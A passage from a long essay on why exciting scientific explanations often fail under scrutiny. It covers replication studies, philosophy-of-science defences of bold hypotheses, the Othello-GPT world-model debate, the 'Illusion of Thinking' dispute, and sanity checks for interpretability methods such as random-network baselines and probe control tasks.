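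- Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence*, report that 49% of 176 replications by graduate students succeeded. Success was more common when the original effect was large and when each participant had taken part in every condition.
- *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) examined five possible predictors of success and found no strong evidence for any of them. It leaves open whether surprising findings in cancer biology replicate less often.
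- Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion 49% of the papers replicated, although Tyner and colleagues also tried other ways of judging success, and the thirteen methods gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

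The last of these is part of a larger programme in which people also tried to predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the best human forecasts were right 76% to 78% of the time. The forecasters may have judged claims they found surprising less likely to replicate, but the Center doesn't report what they based their forecasts on.

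Some evidence suggests that prestigious journals don't simply pick the most surprising and least reliable work. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) gives a replication rate of about 67% for studies from *Nature* and *Science*, compared with about 50% for cognitive psychology and under 30% for social psychology, though the comparison is rough because these are different kinds of study. Dougherty and Horne looked at 45,144 articles and 190 replications and found that citation counts and journal prestige predicted quality weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes went with lower quality.

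The direct evidence that surprising findings replicate less often is one modest correlation from one project. The argument that surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true to begin with is stronger than the data people usually cite for it.

Replication is also an imperfect test for this problem. It can catch results that came from chance or selective reporting, but a faithful replication reproduces any boring cause the original study failed to test for, as repeated demonstrations of Clever Hans did for years. Replication rates may therefore make exciting explanations look better supported than they are.

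### Machine learning, and a study that published everything

In 2005, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where researchers were still experimenting with methods of analysis and reported only their best results. The best-known complaint from inside the field is *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt. One habit they described was failing to identify the source of an improvement. A team would change several things at once, get a better score and credit the new design, when the improvement came from more careful tuning of ordinary settings. They also complained that papers presented speculation as explanation. They blamed these habits partly on incentives, but also on a shortage of experienced reviewers and a feeling that strong results excuse weak arguments. They argued from examples and didn't measure how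 common these habits were.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods could often beat six of those seven. The exciting explanation for the original results was that the new networks were better at the task, and the boring one was that the researchers had compared them with weak baselines.

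Reviewers may not select strongly for anything, including excitement. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which two separate panels reviewed the same sample of papers. The organisers estimated that about 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with the 78% expected by chance. Much of the selection for excitement may therefore happen before review, when researchers decide what to write up, or after it, when readers decide what to talk about.

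Readers rarely see what researchers left out of a paper, but *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports on all 141 hypotheses tested. Biological foundation models are neural networks that learn from records of which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers can treat a network's activations for each gene as a point in space. The exciting possibility is that the arrangement of these points shows which genes regulate which others. One boring alternative is that genes active in the same cells end up close together whether or not either regulates the other.

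An AI system proposed the hypotheses, wrote the code and ran the tests over 52 rounds. It compared each result with null tests on scrambled data, which the paper calls null controls. The totals are approximate:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| Clearly negative | 70 |
| Inconclusive | 30 |
| At least directionally positive | 40 |
| Survived the main null control | 27 |
| Survived the strictest null control | Fewer than 15 |

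At least 15 hypotheses showed large effects at first, but these vanished under strict controls. One measure improved the detection of regulating pairs by 0.112, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It improved detection in all six combinations of tissue and data split, but beat the null control in only one. Another measure gave a positive result in all 24 tests but didn't beat the null control in any of the six combinations.

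The result depended on the choice of control. When Kendiukhov compared the real points with points whose features had been scrambled, the real ones formed significantly more loops in 11 of the network's 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for two other datasets. Kendiukhov then used a control that rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept each gene's number of links, and none of the 24 tests was significant.

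If only the 40 positive results had been published, readers would have seen findings from several branches of geometry that all seemed to point the same way, and could reasonably have concluded that these networks contain a rich map of gene regulation. They wouldn't have known that about 100 other ideas had failed or led nowhere, or that at least 26 of the 40 would fail the strictest control. Publishing only the 27 that survived their main control would have looked more rigorous, but about half of those would fail the strictest control too.

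This is one preprint by one author, and its 141 hypotheses aren't a representative sample, because the AI system built later ones on earlier successes and many are related. The paper breaks down the results of the strictest control by tissue and test but doesn't list which hypotheses passed, so the figure of "fewer than 15" is hard to check. That control probably also rejects some true findings, because a result must beat the toughest of all the scrambled comparisons to pass.

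### Famous debunkings are a selected sample too

The same selection applies to debunkings, including famous ones such as Clever Hans, which people who distrust exciting explanations often cite. Davis noted that a criticism is interesting only if it attacks something people have generally accepted. Few people would have heard of Pfungst if he had confirmed a modest claim about a little-known horse. His investigation is famous partly because so many people had believed in Hans.

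Ioannidis describes the same thing in medical research. Negative results are usually hard to publish, but they become more attractive to publish once another team has reported a positive result, especially if it appeared in a prestigious journal. Extreme claims and equally extreme refutations can then alternate rapidly, which researchers call the Proteus phenomenon. He cites evidence that this pattern is very common in molecular genetics.

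A list of debunkings leaves out dull corrections to claims that had attracted no attention, as well as exciting explanations that survived a proper test. It may also include debunkings that are wrong, since critics can be as attached to a boring explanation as others are to an exciting one.

The ten most famous debunkings could look much the same in a field where most exciting claims are false and in one where most are true. Suppose critics test the 100 published claims from the earlier example, of which 31 are true and 69 have a boring cause. They find the boring cause in 80% of the cases that have one, and wrongly report one in 20% of the others. They will publish about 61 debunkings, and 90% of these will be right. In another field, 90 of the 100 exciting claims are true. Equally good critics there will publish 26 debunkings, and only 31% will be right.

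The objection also applies to large claims about science. "Most published research findings are false" contradicts what most readers of journals assume, so it is the kind of claim that Davis would expect to become famous. Wren adds that Ioannidis relied on other published studies to support it, which weakens his case if most of them are false. The point is neat but limited, since much of Ioannidis's argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on those studies.

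To find out how often boring explanations are right, researchers need to choose which claims to test before they know the outcomes, then report all of them. The large replication projects come closer to this than a list of famous cases does, though *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (2024) warns that the studies people choose to replicate aren't representative of psychology. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results are in, also remove some of the selection based on results. But no large project of either kind has tested a fair sample of exciting explanations, each against its best boring alternative.

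## The case for staying with a bold hypothesis

Some true ideas look wrong at first, and researchers who drop an idea at the first contrary result will discard them along with the false ones. Several philosophers of science have therefore defended early attachment to an exciting explanation, at least for its benefit to science as a whole.

### Protecting a young theory

Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that scientists should prefer bold theories to safe ones. A theory that claims more is less likely to be true, because it can go wrong in more ways, but each of those ways is also a chance to test it. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by about twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919.

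On this account, researchers can propose exciting explanations freely as long as they then try to refute them. That gives them no reason to cling to an explanation, but in *Normal Science and Its Dangers* (1970) Popper wrote that dogmatic scientists have an important role, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that every theory fails to fit some results, and that scientists who reopened the basic questions each time would never get any detailed work done. One of his examples is the moon's orbit, whose closest point to the earth slowly moves round. For about sixty years after Newton first calculated this motion, his theory gave only half the observed amount. A few people suggested changing the law of gravity, but most scientists didn't take the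 idea seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply it.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos tried to explain when such patience is reasonable. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when results don't fit. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and better measurements over the following decades confirmed this. In the twentieth century chemists learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so the measurement was correct but didn't refute the idea behind Prout's proposal.

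Lakatos thought a young research programme deserved this kind of protection only if the adjustments led to new predictions and some of them came true. He called a programme degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit results they already had.

But nobody can tell in advance whether a programme will succeed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier reconciled the odd motion of Uranus with Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but this time Newton's theory was wrong, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist. People also remember the moon and chlorine examples because stubbornness worked, so those examples can't show how often it does.

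Larry Laudan answered this in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating *accepting* a theory (treating it as true) from *pursuing* it (working on it). He thought scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems, but could reasonably pursue one with a poorer record if it was solving new problems faster. In the earlier invented example of a language model's exam score, the probability of a new ability was 12% after the first exam, which is plenty to justify writing fresh questions but far too low to justify announcing the ability.

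### Why a group can gain from stubborn members

Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group can do badly if all its members sensibly choose the most promising approach. Suppose ten scientists can work on approach A, which has a 60% chance of being right, or on approach B, which has a 30% chance. They can't both be right. Anyone working on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Kitcher's.)

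| Working on A | Working on B | Chance that someone solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% |

If all ten ask only which approach is more likely to be right, they will all choose A. The group does much better if some of them work on B, even though B is probably wrong.

Kitcher suggested that ambition can fix this. If everyone is working on A, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit, while the first person to switch to B would have a 15% chance. People who care only about credit will keep switching until three of them are on B, at which point nobody gains by moving. The rewards that fill journals with striking claims can therefore also spread researchers across more ideas. The calculation assumes that everyone knows the odds and what everyone else is working on, which real scientists don't.

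Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) drops the assumption that people know the odds. He begins with stomach ulcers, which some doctors had suspected were caused by bacteria. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up on the idea. But the study had used a stain that didn't show the bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the hypothesis nearly thirty years later, and it turned out to be right.

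In Zollman's computer model, a group of scientists chooses between two methods, one of them slightly better. Each scientist starts with an estimate of how often each method works. In every round they:

1. Use the method they currently think is better, several times.
2. See their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Update their estimates using Bayes' rule, then choose again.

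If a run of bad luck makes everyone abandon the better method, nobody collects more data on it, and the group never discovers its mistake. Zollman found that groups in which every scientist saw everyone's results settled on an answer faster than groups in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results, but they were wrong more often.

Stubbornness can also prevent a group from settling too soon. Suppose two scientists both think a method works 50% of the time, but one is as confident as if she had seen 4 earlier trials, and the other as if he had seen 100. Both then see the method succeed in 3 of 10 new trials. The first scientist's estimate drops to 5/14, or 36%, and the second's to 53/110, or 48%. If both think a rival method works 45% of the time, the first scientist will switch to it, while the stubborn one will keep collecting data on the original method.

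But disagreement helps a group only if it eventually ends. Zollman also found that combining stubbornness with limited communication was harmful, because the group kept disagreeing and failed to settle on the better method.

Later work found that the result about communication depends on the model's settings and assumptions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, small samples and two methods that were almost equally good. Otherwise, more communication was better or made little difference. Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed some of the model's basic assumptions and got very different results under different conditions.

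Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) found some evidence that stubbornness can help. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, they simulated scientists who tend to ignore results that don't fit their beliefs. A moderate bias often helped the group, but a stronger bias hurt it.

The stubborn scientists in Zollman's model help the group because they keep producing evidence that could eventually prove them wrong. Every trial they run is a fair test of the method, and they share the results and update on all of them. A researcher who keeps collecting results that both explanations predict, as von Osten did with his horse, doesn't help in this way, however bold the hypothesis.

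### The price of doubting too much

Nanda complains that most papers aren't sceptical enough, but he also thinks researchers can be too sceptical. To design a good experiment, they often need to work out what would follow if a promising but unproven idea were true, which they can't do if they refuse to take the idea seriously until it's proven.

In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda describes the "bold hypothesis" that started his field, that trained networks contain algorithms people can understand. At the time, most of machine learning treated networks as black boxes. He thinks interpretability researchers fail if they don't believe such understanding is possible. But he also recommends having at least two hypotheses and comparing any impressive number with what shuffled or random data would give. He adds that his most productive work has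 come from exploring a confusing system without much of a hypothesis, so his experience only partly supports the case for bold ideas.

Scepticism also causes practical problems. Every explanation depends on further explanations, so someone who insists on checking them all will never finish anything. Constant questioning can also damage a collaboration, particularly a new one, because a colleague may mistake an attempt to improve the work for distrust. And a sceptic can easily spend weeks on a detail that couldn't change the conclusion and neglect an assumption that the result depends on.

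Since nobody has time to pursue everything, some exciting ideas may not be worth pursuing even if they are true. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, make this argument about three well-known puzzles in neural-network training:

- *Double descent*: as researchers make a network larger, its error on new examples falls, rises, then falls again.
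- *Grokking*: a network gets its training examples perfectly right early on, but does well on new examples only much later.
- The *lottery ticket hypothesis*: a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do just as well if trained alone.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that puzzles such as double descent and grokking seldom matter in real applications, so an explanation that covers only one of them may have little use beyond it. To show how easy such explanations are to produce, they invented one. They rounded the weights of some networks, counted how many were prime numbers, and found that the count tracked performance on new examples in one case of double descent and one of grokking. The pattern is real, but there is no reason to expect it to help with anything else. They would rather use the puzzles to test broad theories, as researchers did when double descent challenged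 the standard view of what happens as models get larger.

They also answer the objection that nobody can predict which research will be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies already rely on such estimates. The reply is reasonable, but they give no evidence of how accurate researchers' estimates are.

Their advice could also badly mislead anyone who used it to decide what to believe. A bug in one laboratory's code is a very narrow explanation, and the field learns almost nothing from finding it, but researchers still have to rule it out before they revise a broad theory. Jeffares and van der Schaar avoid this mistake because they judge by usefulness when choosing between equally accurate explanations.

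### A board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Trapping a line of the opponent's discs between two of your own flips them to your colour, so a single move can change squares far away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was represented only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the model learned to predict the next square without being given a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

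The exciting explanation was that the network worked out the position on the board, which researchers call having a *world model*. The boring one was that it had learned "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, and had no internal representation of the board.

The most boring explanation was that the network had memorised the games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained it without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

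To test whether the network represented the board, they then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. A more powerful, non-linear probe misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network.

A powerful probe can mislead because it might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. The better evidence came from changing the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a legal game,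 with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, which correlations learned from legal games don't obviously explain.

Nanda favoured a different bold idea, that networks generally represent things as directions in their activations. A linear probe can read such directions, so the probe's failure was a problem for this idea. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he admits that the results looked like moderate evidence against it and that the question could have gone either way. But he suspected that the network was using directions for something simpler than black and white.

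While exploring the network, he noticed parts of it that responded on every other move. This led him to try "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player about to move and the colour of the opponent. The network predicts moves for both players, so this is a natural way for it to represent the board.

It also explains why the linear probe failed. Suppose an activation is +1 when a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and a white disc gives the opposite. Over a whole game the activation averages about zero for both colours, so a weighted sum can't tell them apart. A non-linear probe can, by combining the activation with whose turn it is.

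Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for one trained on black, white and empty. Adding a vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc, and left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without it.

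This is close to what Lakatos had in mind. Nanda kept the core idea but changed an assumption about what the directions stood for, which led to a new prediction that came true. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had also predicted that the non-linear probe was relying on something linear. But Nanda got his main results in two and a half days, so the case is little evidence about whether it is wise to hold on to a hypothesis for years.

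The boring explanation may still be partly right. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves at a layer before the one where the full board could be read. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut. But changing the represented board still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

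Work since 2025 has supported the claim that the network represents the board, but has raised doubts about how far it relies on that representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models' internal representations were very similar once aligned. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than probes. However, models that had all learned the same shortcuts might also have similar representations.

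In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. Linear probes could again read "mine", "yours" and "empty", and using one game's probe to alter the board in the other worked almost as well as using that game's own probe. They also renamed all the squares in one game and compared the probes for the two versions. After they rotated one set of probes to match the other as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes given the same treatment. The result is therefore real, but less dramatic than 0.98 alone suggests.

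The most sceptical results are in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. After a little extra training on invented tasks, a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network used in Othello-GPT) scored 0.703 if it had already learned Othello and 0.708 if it had not. In a separate test, a network trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the board it produced still had the correct legal moves.

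So there is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. Much less evidence supports the more exciting claim that such networks understand the game in a way that carries over to other tasks. People who use "world model" for both claims can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and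 1,023 for ten.

The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote out fewer steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much. The exciting explanation was that their apparent reasoning breaks down at a certain level of complexity.

Critics soon offered boring explanations. The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen. It argued that the models had run out of space to write all the moves, and had sometimes written that they were cutting the list short. It also pointed out that Apple had counted the models as failing some puzzles that were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of characters cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

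The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain all of the River Crossing results. The models also did badly on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The space limit explains even less. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If each move takes about ten tokens, they had room for about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191), and they were already failing at ten disks. Lawsen, who had written the reply partly as a joke, later acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

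His reply also reported that models could solve the puzzle with 15 disks when allowed to write a short program instead of listing the moves. This shows they could produce a correct method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have reproduced it from their training data, and writing it doesn't test whether they can carry out a thousand steps without an error.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the answer's length mattered much less. The models still struggled at around eight disks. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Those puzzles must have had a larger boat, which allows a simple routine that works for any number of pairs, so they may be easier than they sound.

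Another boring explanation is that small mistakes add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, it will solve 73% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. That looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with such mistakes by giving a language model the method, asking for one move at a time and taking a vote among repeated answers. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. But the researchers had divided up the task and supplied the plan, so this doesn't show that a model could manage the whole solution alone.

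Neither side's first explanation was entirely right. Impossible puzzles explained part of the River Crossing result, but running out of space didn't explain the failures at eight or ten disks. Those failures were real, though they don't establish a general limit on reasoning.

They are also weak evidence about today's models. Much stronger systems have replaced the ones Apple tested, and many can write and run a program to solve the puzzle, so eight or ten disks shouldn't be taken as a current limit. But a new model's success wouldn't establish why the old ones failed, especially since its training text may now include the puzzles and the argument about them.

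### When pursuit turns into belief

None of these defences gives a researcher a reason to be confident in a bold hypothesis. Kitcher's group does better when three people work on approach B, even if all three know that B has only a 30% chance of being right. Zollman's stubborn scientists help by continuing to collect data, which they could also do without confidence, for example if they were paid to.

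Lakatos accepted that people could reasonably stay with a failing programme as long as they were honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that this rules out almost nothing, because without a time limit supporters can always say that the breakthrough is still to come. The objection is fair if we want a rule for when to stop working on an idea. It has less force against Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it, since a researcher can work on an idea indefinitely without claiming that it is true.

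It can be hard to tell whether a researcher is pursuing an idea or already believes it, because both may spend their days in much the same way. One sign is whether they run experiments that could show the idea is wrong. Nanda's new account of Othello-GPT, for example, could have failed as soon as he trained the new probe. Another sign is whether they build on the idea before testing it. Someone who bases three further studies on an untested explanation has accepted it, even if the paper calls it "tentative".

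Chamberlin, who distrusted affection for a theory, would have doubted that anyone can pursue a hypothesis for long without coming to believe it. Defenders of bold hypotheses can answer that few people would spend years on an idea if they thought it had a 12% chance of being right. If both are correct, science depends partly on people who are more confident than their evidence justifies, and someone else has to test the boring explanation.

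## The view that research tools produce explanations too easily

A careful researcher with no favourite theory and no career at stake can still end up with a false but exciting explanation if her tools produce one whatever she studies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many tools for studying neural networks return a plausible explanation even for a network with random weights. On this view, a finding about a trained network means little until someone has run the same analysis on random networks and found a clear difference.

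### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels. Bennett and colleagues looked for voxels whose signal changed while a photograph was showing, and counted a change only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

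Bennett and colleagues found 16 such voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and they tend to pass in clusters because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. When the researchers applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even with a very lenient threshold.

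Every major software package already offered these corrections. But Bennett and colleagues later reported in a journal article that only 60% to 75% of the 2008 brain-imaging studies they checked in five journals had used one, as had 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session. They suspected that people didn't want to risk losing their results. The software made the mistake easy, but the rewards for positive results probably helped keep it common. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post, credited it with changing how people think about these corrections.

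### Random networks that seem to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found several that were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

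A correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss because it does predict sentiment. The boring explanation is that it is picking up individual words. In a random network, the word "awful" starts out as the same random vector every time, and traces of that vector survive in later layers, so a probe can learn to associate those traces with bad reviews.

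The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones. If *B* is the number of random networks, the test computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 4%. Using 20 random networks can be enough to get *p* below 5%, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21.

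The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | Every layer of trained BERT beats guessing by a wide margin, but no layer is distinguishable from the random networks |
| Part of speech of a word | Only the middle layers of trained BERT beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | The later layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model, beat the random networks |

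The sentiment result shows that a probe's success on this task is poor evidence of anything beyond the words in the review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a test can miss a real difference.

The geography task comes from earlier research suggesting that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add spatial information, but a good deal of it was already in the word vectors before the model combined any words. That information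 isn't trivial, since the model learned its word vectors in training.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

A random network can expose some bad explanations but not others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests, as with the salmon.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the kind being considered fits badly, as with the linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.
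- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: a probe shows that someone can read sentiment from the activations, but the researcher claims that the network works it out or uses it.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the most serious problem because collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Its example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals the input. A researcher who disables B sees no change and concludes that A produces the output, while another who disables A concludes that B does. Both ablations are sound and the two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity won't decide between them.

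A different intervention will distinguish the two explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the theory that only B matters. In the same way, forcing B to 1 refutes the theory that only A matters. But in a large network with many backup routes, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the explanations.

Something similar happened with a well-known method for editing facts in language models, which Nanda described in his interview with Wiblin. Researchers changed a model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that they had replaced the stored fact. But the model would also give those directions if they had only added a new signal strong enough to drown out the old one. Such a signal could also make the model bring up Rome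 where it doesn't belong. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome", which fits an added signal but not a replaced fact.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Researchers had been finding problems like these for years. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. If a network calls a picture a dog and the map highlights the dog, the map can seem to explain the decision even if it doesn't.

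Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a useful saliency map has to depend on the network's weights. Suppose a network computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> from two pixels. One common kind of map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which here means *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, so changing the weights must change the map. The researchers tested whether the maps of real networks changed when they replaced the weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels and compared its maps with the original network's.

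*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that two popular ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that didn't depend on the network's weights or training data. A program that only traces edges can produce equally convincing pictures. It can outline a dog in a photo, for example, but the outline contains no information about how the network recognised the dog.

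But a map can pass the test and still highlight the wrong region, because passing only shows that the map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new method, found that the maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

Failing the sanity check isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it, including one from a random network. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted whichever object the network was trained to name, and its maps differed from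 those of a random network. The original failure was real, but it didn't show that the method always ignores the network.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe may learn the task itself, which was the worry about the non-linear probe on Othello-GPT. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They then made a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as an adverb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

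selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task. But the small neural network also learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

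Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises them.

The control score then depends on the network as well as the probe, which is a problem for the measure. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed method scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, so it looked like the least selective method in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers concluded that random labels don't guarantee that the control score comes from the probe alone.

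Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that the control task isn't much like the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation.

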